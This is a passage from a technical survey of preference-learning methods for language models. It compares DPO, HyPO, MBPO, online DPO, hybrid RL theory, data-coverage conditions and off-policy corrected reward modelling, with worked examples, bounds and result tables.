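| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 0.37 | 27.1 |
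| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 2.43 | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 2.51 | 49.0 |

The 6-point gain for the larger model is much larger than the variation between runs. The 4-point gain for the smaller model is less certain, because both methods' win rates varied by about 2.5 points. A larger $\beta$ would also have kept DPO closer to the reference policy, so a comparison at equal KL divergence, like the one Tang and colleagues made, would better show how much the fresh samples contribute.

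The team also trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2.0, after correction for length, HyPO won 30.7% of comparisons, DPO 28.4% and the original model 26.0%. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, DPO lowered the average score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO still has a lower win rate than PPO on TL;DR. They suggest that a learned reward model may generalise better, which would fit the results of Swamy and colleagues. HyPO saves the memory that PPO needs for a reward model and a value function, but unlike DPO, it has to generate answers throughout training. A team that already has a good reward model has little reason not to use it to score those answers.

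Some related methods add a forward KL penalty to DPO instead, so a team can generate all the samples in advance. Those samples cannot include new kinds of answers the policy starts to write during training.

### Stored and fresh answers in one reinforcement learning batch

Stored answers can also go through the same reinforcement learning loss as fresh ones. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Balancing Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models by Adversarial Negative Mining*, tried this with models that read both images and text. Such models sometimes answer from general expectations instead of looking at the picture. The method, MBPO, trains on two sources:

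- **Stored pairs.** The team took 10,000 chosen answers from an existing instruction dataset. To create the rejected answers, they altered each image slightly so that the model found the chosen answer less likely, and then had the model answer again.
- **Fresh answers.** The policy wrote 16 answers to each of about 2,000 multiple-choice and yes/no questions, and a program checked them.

MBPO uses a variant of GRPO, so an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. A fresh answer gets a reward of 2 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If 4 of the 16 are correct, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so the advantage is +1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. A stored pair forms a group of two, with a reward of 2 for the chosen answer and 0 for the rejected one. The average and the standard deviation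 are both 1, so the advantages are +1 and −1.

Rewards of 20 and 0 would give the same result, so this scheme cannot represent how strongly someone preferred the chosen answer. A stored pair also keeps its advantages of +1 and −1 however well the policy has learned it, whereas fresh answers to a question have zero advantage once all 16 are correct. DPO instead reduces a pair's weight as the policy's margin on that pair grows.

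The probability ratio $\rho$, which corrects for slightly outdated samples, is also difficult to apply to stored answers. For a fresh answer, it starts at 1 and stays close to 1. The equivalent correction for a stored answer would divide by the answer's probability under the model that wrote it. Teams often don't know this probability, and it doesn't exist for answers written by people.

Even a known ratio can be extreme, because it is a product of per-token ratios. Suppose an older model gave each token in a 100-token answer a probability of 50% and the current policy gives each 40%. The ratio is $0.8^{100}$, or about 2 in 10 billion. If the two probabilities were swapped, the ratio would be about 5 billion.

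Clipping does not solve this. A chosen answer with a tiny ratio gets a tiny gradient, and one with a huge ratio gets no gradient because clipping removes it. A rejected answer with a huge ratio is the dangerous case. PPO takes the smaller of its clipped and unclipped terms, which here is the unclipped one, so one such answer can dominate the update. Token-by-token ratios are less extreme, but individual tokens can cause the same problem.

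MBPO avoids extreme ratios by dividing by the probability under the previous version of the policy, for both stored and fresh answers. Every ratio therefore starts at 1, but the ratio no longer corrects for where the answer came from, so the update just makes chosen answers more likely and rejected answers less likely. Clipping limits the change within a batch, but the limit resets with each new batch, so a rejected answer's probability can keep falling. A KL penalty can help, although GRPO's usual estimate of the KL divergence is correct only for answers sampled from the current policy. Liu and colleagues used a small learning rate and took the rejected answers from the model itself, which probably kept the mismatch between the stored answers and the policy modest.

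They also trained on each source separately. The table shows two of their ten measures: MM-Vet (a general test of vision and language) and the rate at which the model mentioned objects not in the image.

| Training data | MM-Vet, Qwen2-VL-7B | Invented objects, Qwen2-VL-7B | MM-Vet, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Invented objects, Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.9 | 10.9 | 62.2 | 14.1 |
| Stored pairs | 59.8 | 7.8 | 61.3 | 7.5 |
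| Fresh answers | 61.0 | 8.5 | 63.0 | 9.1 |
| Both | 61.6 | 7.5 | 64.4 | 6.4 |

The combination had the best score on seven of the ten measures with Qwen2-VL and on six with Qwen2.5-VL. The stored pairs reduced invented objects more than the fresh answers did, while the fresh answers raised the MM-Vet score more. However, the two sources contained different questions, and the checker supplied information that was not in the pairs. The experiment therefore supports training on two complementary datasets at once, but it doesn't show whether a policy benefits from pairs that have already trained its reward model.

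### Labelling fresh pairs and adding them to the stored ones

Fresh answers can also become preference pairs themselves. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, describe iterative DPO as a way of converting offline DPO into an online algorithm. One version of the loop that keeps the stored data is:

1. Train the policy on the stored pairs with DPO.
2. Have the current policy write two answers to each of a set of prompts.
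3. Ask a person, a reward model or another language model which answer is better.
4. Add the new pairs to the stored ones and train with DPO again.
5. Return to step 2 with the updated policy.

If the policy is updated after every small batch, the method is usually called online DPO. Stored and fresh pairs can share a batch without any correction, because the DPO loss models only which of two given answers the labeller prefers, regardless of where the answers came from. The extreme ratios of the previous method therefore do not arise.

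Labelling takes the most work. One round with 20,000 prompts requires 40,000 generated answers and 20,000 labels, and three rounds require 60,000 labels. People can label in weekly rounds, as they did for Bai and colleagues, but they cannot keep up with a policy that changes every few minutes. The iterative methods that Song and colleagues discuss get their labels from a reward model instead.

A reward model fitted to the stored pairs can label fresh samples without human annotators. Swamy and colleagues' online runs showed that such labels can help even though they add no human judgement. Labels from people add new information and can correct the reward model's mistakes on new kinds of answer. Methods such as SimpleMix address the separate question of how many stored pairs to keep in the mixture.

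### Hybrid reinforcement learning

The theory behind these methods comes from hybrid reinforcement learning, which combines a fixed dataset with new experience. Yuda Song, first author of the HyPO paper, and others studied it in *Hybrid RL* (2022), as did Ball and colleagues in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2023). Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi point out in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that this work assumes access to the true reward during online training. That assumption holds for a video game, where the score is the reward, but not when the reward comes from a model fitted to old labels.

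Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Augmenting Online RL with Offline Data is All You Need*, give a simple formula for what the stored data is worth. Their algorithm pools all the data, estimates how good each policy is and how uncertain that estimate is, and tries the policy with the highest plausible value. With $N_0$ stored attempts and $N_1$ fresh ones, and leaving out constants and logarithms,

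$$\text{shortfall} \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{N_0/C + N_1}}$$

The coefficient $C$ measures how poorly the stored data covers the best policy. It is 1 if the best policy generated the data, and it can be arbitrarily large. If $C$ is 10, 10,000 stored attempts are worth 1,000 fresh ones. Adding those stored attempts to 1,000 fresh ones doubles the effective amount of data and reduces the shortfall by 29%.

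That 29% is also the largest improvement the formula allows over the better of the two sources used alone. If one source is worth much more than the other, adding the less valuable one changes little. By this measure, the main benefit of combining them is that a team doesn't need to know in advance which source is better. Macuglia and colleagues cite a similar 2021 result, in which pre-training on non-expert data brought no statistical improvement when the true reward was available online.

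The guarantee requires the algorithm's uncertainty estimates to be valid and to shrink quickly enough as data arrives. Huang and colleagues show how to meet these conditions in small problems with a finite table of states, and in problems with linear rewards. Language models do not come with such estimates. Where the conditions hold, very poor stored data does little harm. If $C$ is as large as $N_0$, the whole dataset counts as only one fresh attempt, and the guarantee is nearly the same as for online learning alone.

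The result is different for regret, the total reward lost while learning. In a test problem with three steps, five states and ten actions, combining stored data with online learning led to slightly higher regret than online learning alone when the stored data came from the best policy. The algorithm kept trying the actions missing from the data, which were the bad ones. Exploratory data from weaker policies reduced regret more. In RLHF, the final policy usually matters more than the answers produced during training, unless real users see those answers.

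### When the feedback is a preference

*Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to preference pairs. Its algorithm, HPO, has the same full name as HyPO but works more like online DPO. In each round, the policy and a second sampling policy each generate an answer, and someone labels the pair. The policy then trains with the DPO loss on all the fresh pairs so far and on $\gamma$ pairs drawn from the stored data. An extra term encourages exploration by lowering the probability of answers typical of the sampling policy.

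After $T$ rounds, again leaving out constants and logarithms,

$$\text{shortfall} \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\left(1 + \frac{\gamma}{T}\right)\frac{S}{T}}$$

where $S$ measures how much there is left to explore. Informative stored pairs reduce $S$, but using more of them increases the factor in brackets. If $\gamma$ equals $T$, this factor is 2, so the pairs must at least halve $S$ for the guarantee to improve. If they teach the policy nothing, the bound is 41% higher than for online learning alone, and with $\gamma$ nine times as large as $T$, it is more than three times as high. A higher upper limit does not prove worse performance, but Bose and colleagues also expect too large a share of stored pairs to tie the policy to old behaviour and hinder exploration.

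The theorem assumes that the network can represent the best policy, that no answer's log-ratio exceeds a fixed limit, and that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. It also assumes that the stored and fresh labels reflect the same true reward. If the stored labels came from people with different preferences, they could make the policy worse, and online learning alone could then do better than combining the two sources.

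For linear problems with $d$ features, the bound becomes roughly $\sqrt{d\, d_{\text{hyb}}/T}$, where $d_{\text{hyb}}$ is the number of directions that the stored pairs leave almost unexplored. With 100 features and 25 such directions, the bound on the shortfall is half the $\sqrt{d^2/T}$ bound for online learning. Halving the online bound with fresh labels alone would take four times as many labels. The stored answers don't need to be good, because even a comparison between two poor answers can reveal which features people like. The gain can be much larger than in the formula with a single coefficient $C$, since stored and fresh data can each cover what the other lacks.

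Bose and colleagues also conclude that HPO beats the limit for stored pairs alone, $\sqrt{d^2/N_0}$, whenever $d_{\text{hyb}}$ is noticeably smaller than $d$, but this also depends on the amounts of data. With 100,000 stored pairs, 1,000 fresh labels and the same 100 features, the limit for stored pairs is 0.32, while HPO's bound is 1.58. If $R$ is the largest possible reward, HPO's bound also contains a factor of $e^{2R}$, which is about 22,000 when $R$ is 5. HPO may still be better here, but the theorem does not prove it.

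In a test on an artificial problem with 500 possible answers, 100 features and 500 stored pairs, HPO came closer to the best policy than offline or online methods that used the same total number of pairs. The fresh labels in this test came from the true preference model. If a reward model fitted to the stored pairs supplies them instead, the theorem no longer applies, because it requires fresh labels that give new evidence about what people prefer.

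### When the raters are unreliable

Stored labels may come from people who were careless or judged by a different standard. *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2024) presents warmPref-PS, a method that allows for this possibility and learns first from stored comparisons, then from numerical scores for fresh choices. The method describes a rater with two numbers. Deliberateness $c$ is how consistently the rater picks the answer they consider better, and knowledgeability $k$ is how close their idea of a good answer is to the truth.

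Let $w$ be the true reward weights, $v$ the rater's idea of them, $a$ an answer's features and $R$ a score for a fresh answer. The practical version of the method minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{\text{fresh}} (R - w \cdot a)^2 \;-\; \sum_{\text{stored}} \log \sigma\big(c\, v \cdot (a^+ - a^-)\big) \;+\; \frac{k^2}{2}\,\|w - v\|^2$$

plus a term for prior beliefs. The fresh scores determine $w$ directly, while the stored pairs determine $v$. If $k$ is large, $v$ has to stay close to $w$, so the stored pairs have a strong influence on the result. If $k$ is small, the two can differ, and the pairs have little influence. Before each choice the method adds random noise to this loss, minimises it, and picks the answer that looks best under the resulting $w$. The noise makes it explore.

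In simulations with ten possible answers, as few as five stored comparisons from a mediocre rater reduced regret by 25 to 50%. Poor data is mainly a problem when the method overestimates the rater's reliability, because it then gives their labels too much weight. Agnihotri and colleagues found that wrong values of $c$ or $k$ raised regret, but over the range they tested, the method still did better than the same approach without stored data.

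The guarantee requires linear rewards, a finite set of answers, and a nonzero chance of each answer appearing in the stored data. If $\mu$ is the smallest such chance and $N$ is the number of pairs, one of the guarantee's error terms is $(1-\mu)^{2N}$. With ten equally likely answers and 20 pairs, this is about 0.015. For a language model, many good answers have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing, so the term stays close to 1 for any realistic dataset and the guarantee is of little use.

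The source of the fresh scores also matters. Agnihotri and colleagues mention scores from reward models trained on preference data and scores from a single user to whom a model is adapting. The second fits their analysis better, because the user's scores are new evidence, and $k$ then describes how closely the user's taste matches the general public's. A reward model trained on the same stored pairs would repeat the raters' mistakes, and the method would count them as new evidence. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) extends the approach to tasks with several steps and unknown transitions.

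### Demonstrations first, preferences afterwards

Macuglia and colleagues analyse a sequence that resembles the usual RLHF pipeline, in which a policy first imitates an expert and then learns from preferences. Their method, BRIDGE, uses $n$ demonstrations to define a set of policies that behave much like the expert, and this set narrows as $n$ grows. During online training, BRIDGE compares only policies within the set. Leaving out constants and most logarithms, its regret after $T$ comparisons is at most

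$$\sqrt{T \log\left(1 + \frac{T}{n}\right)} \;+\; \sqrt{\frac{T}{n\,\gamma_{\min}}}$$

where $\gamma_{\min}$ is the smallest probability of any state and action that the expert ever visits. With 100 comparisons, increasing the number of demonstrations from 100 to 10,000 lowers the first term from 8.3 to 1.0. With unlimited demonstrations, both terms vanish.

The strongest assumption is that the expert is optimal. The theorem also requires a finite number of states, known features that determine people's preferences, and labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model. In language generation, a state is the whole text so far, so $\gamma_{\min}$ is the probability of the least likely answer the expert might give. If that is $10^{-20}$, even a million demonstrations leave the second term at 100 million.

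BRIDGE had lower regret than imitation alone or preference learning alone in two small discrete problems and two simulated control tasks. Its performance depended on the width of the set and the quality of the demonstrations. If the set is too narrow or the demonstrations are poor, the set can exclude the best policy. Further comparisons cannot correct this because BRIDGE searches only within the set. It can therefore perform worse than online learning from scratch.

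The risk would be greater if a team treated the chosen answers in a preference dataset as demonstrations, since those answers may not be good. A KL penalty is safer than a fixed boundary in this respect because the policy can still move away from the stored answers if doing so raises the reward enough.

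## Whether the stored data covers the answers the policy will give

Most of the guarantees described so far contain a coefficient for how well the stored data covers some policy. They differ in which policies the data has to cover, which matters because no dataset covers everything a language model could write. In theory, DPO needs much broader coverage than training on fresh samples with a reward model.

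### Global, single-policy and local coverage

If the reference policy generated the stored answers, coverage depends on the ratio of another policy's probability of generating an answer to the reference policy's. Each of the following conditions limits that ratio.

- Global coverage limits it for every possible policy $\pi$:

$$\max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}}$$

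- Single-policy coverage limits it only for the best policy $\pi^\star$:

$$\max_{x,y} \frac{\pi^\star(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_\star$$

- Local coverage, also called KL-ball coverage, limits it for every policy within a KL divergence of $K$ from the reference policy:

$$\max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_K \quad \text{whenever } \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le K$$

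In the earlier summarisation example, the reference policy writes a short summary 70% of the time, a medium one 29% and a very long one 1%. We treat each kind as a single answer. A policy could write only very long summaries, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ is 1/0.01, or 100. If the best policy writes 90% medium, 9.5% short and 0.5% very long summaries, its largest ratio is 0.90/0.29, so $C_\star$ is 3.1. A policy with a KL divergence of at most 1 can write very long summaries up to 36% of the time, so $C_1$ is 36.

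If the reference policy never wrote very long summaries, no finite $C_{\text{glo}}$ would exist. Local coverage would still hold, because a policy that wrote even one very long summary in a million would have an infinite KL divergence from the reference policy and fall outside the KL limit.

### DPO and answers the data never shows

Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage. Without it, a policy can fit the stored data closely and still do infinitely badly on the RLHF objective.

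Suppose the reference policy writes answers A and B but never C. DPO's implied reward for an answer is $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant for the prompt. If this reward is allowed a mean squared error of 0.01 on the reference policy's answers, it can be 0.1 too low for both A and B. With $\beta = 0.1$, that error multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{-0.1/0.1}$, or 0.37. The best policy puts all its probability on A and B, so the fitted policy puts only 37% there and the other 63% on C. The log-ratio for C is $\log(0.63/0)$, so the reverse KL is infinite.

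A closer fit reduces C's share, but at a mean squared error of 0.0001, C still gets about 10% and the reverse KL is still infinite.

This error doesn't change the DPO loss, because lowering the probabilities of A and B by the same factor leaves the gap between their log-ratios unchanged. The policy could put 99% of its probability on C and have the same loss. Song and colleagues assume a more accurate fit than the DPO loss can guarantee, to show that DPO can fail even then. Their counterexample for IPO works the same way, with a policy that minimises the IPO loss exactly.

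The proof shows only that such a policy exists, and training may not find it. A language model never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, but if the reference policy gave C a probability of $10^{-30}$, the KL divergence in the example would still be about 43. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty would be 4.3, which exceeds any possible gain in reward if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

Song and colleagues also ran a simulation with 500 unrelated answers, using data that covered only half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the unseen answers, even though the data contained no information about their quality.

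The result can be much better when answers share features. Suppose A has only one feature, C has only another, and B has half of each. If B is labeled better than A, a linear model will rank C above B. DPO then correctly raises the probability of C, which is not in the data, and lowers the probabilities of A and B. (The printed example swaps the two reward weights, which would make A the best answer.) In a simulation with 100 answers and 16 features, DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model both raised the probability of the best answer, which was not in the data, while the chosen answers became less likely. So it is not always a bad sign when chosen answers become less likely, as Tang and colleagues observed.

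When global coverage holds, DPO's shortfall is at most proportional to $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of DPO's implied reward on the reference policy's answers.

### Why bounded scores help

A reward model with bounded scores can't cause the same failure. The best policy for a reward model only reweights the reference policy's answers, so if the reference policy gives C a probability of zero, any finite score leaves it at zero. Song and colleagues prove that if every score lies between $-R'$ and $R'$, then

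$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2R'}{\beta}, \qquad \text{shortfall} \lesssim C_K \sqrt{\varepsilon_r} \quad \text{with } K = \frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

where $\varepsilon_r$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's answers. The data therefore needs to cover only policies within this KL limit. The DR-PO theorem uses the same kind of local coefficient, and an idealised HyPO with a strict KL limit has the same guarantee.

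The scores must be bounded, because reinforcement learning would fail just as DPO does if a reward model could give C an infinite score. This assumption is reasonable because teams often clip or normalise rewards. DPO has no comparable limit, because its implied reward is a log-ratio that can grow indefinitely.

However, the local condition may be only slightly weaker than the global one. With $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the KL limit is 20. In the summarisation example, a policy that writes only very long summaries has the largest possible KL divergence, 4.6, so every policy is within the limit and both coefficients are 100. With longer answers, where the rarest might have a probability of $2^{-100}$, a policy within the limit can still write that answer about 30% of the time, so the local coefficient is about 30% of the global one. The theorem shows a real difference in how the two methods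 can fail, but it doesn't establish how much better fresh samples will be for a language model.

### Reward errors on rare answers

Fresh samples do not make the reward model's scores correct. The reward model also learned from stored answers, and its measured error is a poor guide to how well it scores answers that were rare in that data.

Suppose the reference policy writes a certain kind of answer once in a million attempts. The reward model scores it 1.5 points above every other answer, although it is no better. This mistake adds only about 0.000002 to the mean squared error on the reference policy's answers, so a test on held-out pairs would almost certainly miss it. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy for this reward model multiplies the answer's relative probability by $e^{15}$, or about 3.3 million, and writes it 77% of the time. The KL divergence is about 10, well within the limit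 in the theorem. Song and colleagues note more generally that a bounded KL still allows the error to grow exponentially.

One remedy is pessimism, which means judging a policy by the lowest value that is plausible given the data. The one-in-a-million answer would then get a low score, because almost no labels support a high one. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that an offline algorithm can compete with any target policy the data covers. According to Song and colleagues, the algorithm relies on pessimism and needs too much computation for language models. They conjecture that the usual KL penalty can't replace pessimism when the data covers only the best policy.

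### Greedy sampling without pessimism

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, provide a partial answer to this conjecture. Their offline algorithm fits a reward model to the stored pairs and uses the best policy for it, with no allowance for uncertainty. For rewards between 0 and 1, any policy that is optimal for some reward function satisfies

$$e^{-1/\beta} \le \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le e^{1/\beta}$$

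This limit is much stronger than one on the KL divergence because it applies to each answer separately. With $\beta = 0.1$, no such policy can give any answer more than about 22,000 times as often as the reference policy does. The data therefore needs to cover only the reference policy, which it does automatically if that policy generated the answers in the data.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the number of pairs needed to come within $\epsilon$ of the best policy is at most

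$$\frac{6}{\beta}\; e^{2/\beta + 1}\; \frac{C \log(N/\delta)}{\epsilon}$$

where $C$ measures how well the data covers the reference policy, $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions, and $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. Halving $\epsilon$ only doubles the number of pairs, whereas under a $1/\epsilon^2$ rate it would quadruple it.

Because of the exponential factor, the part of the formula that depends on $\beta$ rises from about 120 at $\beta = 1$ to about 80 billion at $\beta = 0.1$. The KL penalty can therefore replace pessimism in this theorem, but the guarantee is useful only when the penalty is strong. The guarantee also requires the true reward to be among the candidates and the policy to be exactly optimal for the fitted reward, while PPO stops after a limited number of updates. Wu and colleagues tested only the online version of their method, with six possible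 answers and $\beta = 1$, and it did almost as well as methods that explore deliberately.

### When covering one good policy is enough for offline training

*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion about offline training. Its theorem applies to DPO, IPO and related losses, and requires the data to cover only a benchmark policy. For DPO with Bradley-Terry labels, this benchmark is the optimal policy. Coverage here means, roughly, that if a candidate policy's log-probabilities are accurate on the stored answers, they must also be accurate on the benchmark's answers.

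This result and Song and colleagues' seem to conflict because they measure failure differently. Agarwal and colleagues bound $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star \,\|\, \pi)$, which averages over the best policy's answers. In the counterexample with A, B and C, this divergence is $\log(1/0.37)$, or about 1, even though the reverse KL from the reference policy is infinite. A policy can therefore look acceptable by this measure while giving an unseen answer 63% of the time.

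They also assume that all log-probabilities are bounded, which rules out the counterexample. Every policy, including the benchmark, then gives every answer at least some minimum probability, so covering the benchmark means learning something about every answer, either from data or through shared features. This makes the condition closer to global coverage than it first appears.

Their bound also depends on the curvature of the loss near its minimum. When the loss is nearly flat, policies with very different log-ratios can have almost the same loss. With $\beta = 0.1$, a log-ratio gap of 73 between the preferred and rejected answers gives a DPO loss of about 0.0007, and a gap of 100 gives about 0.00005. IPO's squared loss has the same curvature everywhere.

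Agarwal and colleagues tested this on Reddit summaries with a 770-million-parameter T5 model and Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge. DPO and IPO both improved the policy at first. DPO's performance peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while IPO's stayed near its best. By the end, the average gap was 73 under DPO and about 5 under IPO. The experiment supports the part of the theory about curvature, but it did not vary data coverage.

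### New labels can improve coverage

A stored dataset's coverage is fixed, but a team can improve coverage by collecting new labelled pairs during training. Suppose the best kind of answer makes up 1% of the reference policy's output. A batch of 10,000 pairs, which holds 20,000 answers, then contains about 200 of that kind. If training on that batch raises the share to 30%, the next batch of the same size contains about 6,000.

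Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove that ordinary on-policy DPO can improve its data coverage without any special exploration. Their algorithm is a version of iterative DPO in which the labels follow the true preferences and each round trains only on its own new pairs. If the batch is large enough, each update brings the policy closer to the optimum, where coverage is better, so the next batch is more informative.

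To bring the error in the policy's parameters down to $\epsilon$, leaving out constants, the number of labelled pairs grows as

$$C \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} \;\text{ with on-policy rounds,} \qquad \frac{C}{\epsilon^2} \;\text{ with pairs from the initial policy only}$$

Reducing $\epsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.01 takes twice as many pairs with on-policy rounds but 100 times as many with stored pairs. The figure for stored pairs is a worst-case lower bound, so no offline method can do better on every problem. The coefficient $C$ compares how much the answers' features vary under different policies, and it can be much smaller than the largest probability ratio.

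The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the policy's log-probabilities are linear in known features, and that the policy can represent the optimum exactly. Kim and colleagues also propose using an optimal design, computed before training, to choose which answers to label. This method needs only two rounds and removes the dependence on coverage, so a carefully planned dataset can do much better than one sampled from the reference policy. In their language model experiments, on-policy DPO outperformed off-policy DPO and kept improving over successive rounds.

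These results do not explain why PPO with an old reward model beats DPO, because the lower limit applies to every method that learns only from the initial policy's labelled pairs. That includes a method that fits a reward model to those pairs and uses it to score new answers, however many it scores. Kim and colleagues compare new labels with old ones, whereas Song and colleagues compare two ways of using the same labels.

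Another coverage result, from a team at ETH Zurich and Google Research, links coverage to the quality of a policy. In *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) measure how well a policy $\pi$ covers the best policy by averaging $\pi^\star/\pi$ over the best policy's answers. They prove that this coefficient is at most

$$1 + \kappa\, \frac{J(\pi^\star) - J(\pi)}{\beta}$$

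where $J$ is the objective with its KL penalty and $\kappa$ grows roughly as $e^{2R/\beta}$ for rewards between 0 and $R$. A policy that scores nearly as well as the best one must therefore also write the best policy's answers reasonably often. Without the KL penalty, this would be false. If two answers have rewards of 1 and 0.99, a policy that always writes the slightly worse one loses almost nothing but never produces the better one.

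With $R = \beta = 1$, $\kappa$ is about 9, and a policy within 0.1 of the optimum has a coefficient of at most 1.9. With $\beta = 0.1$, the limit for such a policy rises to about 500 million. The principle is still useful for deciding which model should generate the next answers for people to label. Huang and colleagues recommend choosing the policy with the highest estimated value, even if that policy came from an imperfect reward model. They also recommend offline training on all the pairs collected during the online run, and prove that this training converges to the best policy.

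Labels can be uninformative even when coverage is good. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that comparing an answer with a much worse one gives little information. If two new answers have rewards of 5 and 6, they beat an old answer with a reward of 0 in 99.3% and 99.8% of comparisons, and telling them apart reliably takes about 2,000 labels each. Against an old answer with a reward of 5, they win 50% and 73% of the time, and about 35 labels each are enough.

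Chen and colleagues therefore update the comparison policy at intervals, and prove that the number of labels needed then grows polynomially with the range of rewards instead of exponentially. Wu and colleagues always compare a new answer with one from the reference policy, an approach that Chen and colleagues expect to work badly. Their different assumptions explain much of the disagreement. Wu and colleagues limit rewards to between 0 and 1, so the best possible answer beats the worst only 73% of the time.

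The table shows how the main assumptions differ.

| Result | What the data must cover | New preference labels | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, DPO and IPO | Every possible answer | No | Fails if any answer has zero probability |
| Song and colleagues, reward model and fresh samples | Policies within a KL limit | No | The coefficient can be enormous |
| Wu and colleagues, offline | The reference policy | No | Exponential in $1/\beta$ |
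| Agarwal and colleagues | A benchmark policy | No | Requires bounded log-probabilities |
| Kim and colleagues, on-policy | The best policy, through features | Yes | Linear policies and exact labels |
| Huang and colleagues | Nothing in advance; the policies collect their own data | Yes | Exponential in $1/\beta$ |

### Correcting the reward model without new labels

New labels are expensive, so *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reuses the old ones with different weights. The method, OCRM, gives more weight to stored pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. For a pair with answers $y^+$ and $y^-$, the weight is

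$$w = \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)\,\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

With these weights, the average loss on the stored pairs equals, in expectation, the loss on pairs from the current policy. Training alternates between the policy and the reward model:

1. Train the policy with PPO on 100,000 samples.
2. Compute the weights for the stored pairs and retrain the reward model.
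3. Make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, and reset the value function and the optimiser.
4. Train the policy again, and repeat once more if desired.

The correction is less reliable when the stored data contains few answers like those the policy now gives. Suppose the summarisation policy now writes very long summaries 80% of the time, but each stored summary had only a 1% chance of being very long. Only about 5 of 50,000 stored pairs would then compare two very long summaries. Each of those pairs would get a weight of 6,400, and together they would make up about 64% of the total weight, so the reward model would depend mostly on about five noisy labels. The same problem appears in OCRM's theoretical error bound, which grows in proportion to the largest possible weight.

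To keep a few pairs from dominating, the language model experiments used flattened weights, mainly by raising them to the power 0.001. A ratio of one billion then becomes a weight of 1.02, so the flattening also removes almost all of the correction that the theory requires.

The table shows how often the policies' answers beat the datasets' reference answers, as judged by an 8-billion-parameter reward model instead of people. The Pythia 1B summarisation results are averages over three runs, and the others come from single runs. Pythia 6.9B was trained with GRPO rather than PPO.

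| Method | Pythia 1B, summaries | Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | Pythia 2.8B, summaries | Pythia 6.9B, summaries | Pythia 1B, chat | Qwen2.5 1.5B, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.7% | 76.1% | 64.8% | 70.3% | 12.4% | 67.6% |
| PPO or GRPO | 62.9% | 80.5% | 47.3% | 64.9% | 21.3% | 66.1% |
| OCRM, two stages | 71.4% | 87.7% | 63.4% | 78.6% | 25.3% | 68.5% |
| OCRM, three stages | 73.6% | 89.6% | 75.4% | 79.8% | 24.5% | 69.5% |

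With three stages, OCRM gained 9 to 28 percentage points over PPO on summaries, but only about 3 on chat. The 28-point gain, with Pythia 2.8B, comes from a single run in which PPO did much worse than DPO. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the training labels and the final judgements for summaries, the win rate was 57.0% with PPO and 70.4% with OCRM. Retraining the reward model instead on synthetic labels for the policy's own answers averaged 57.1% on summaries with Pythia 1B, below PPO.

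Much of OCRM's gain over PPO seems to come from moving the KL reference. In a single-run ablation with Pythia 1B, PPO won 59.6% of comparisons, and resetting the value function and optimiser gave 60.0%. Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model gave 67.5%. Full OCRM reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. About two thirds of the improvement from PPO to three-stage OCRM came without changing the reward model. Weakening PPO's KL penalty also helped, but less than OCRM did.

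The rest of the gain may not come from the weights either. Results from repeated PPO runs varied by almost 3 points, and the ablation did not include a reward model retrained with equal weights. Changing the flattening exponent from 0.001 to 0.03 also had no consistent effect. OCRM is a promising way to train a policy for longer on the same labels, but these experiments don't establish that it works by correcting for distribution shift.

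### Theory and experiment

Tang and colleagues found that coverage alone did not explain the gap between online and offline training. This doesn't contradict Song and colleagues, because the two studies mean different things by coverage. The shuffled online pairs in Tang and colleagues' test were varied, but they were still a tiny fraction of everything the policy could write, so they did not meet the global condition. Under the theory, IPO can therefore fail on the shuffled data too.

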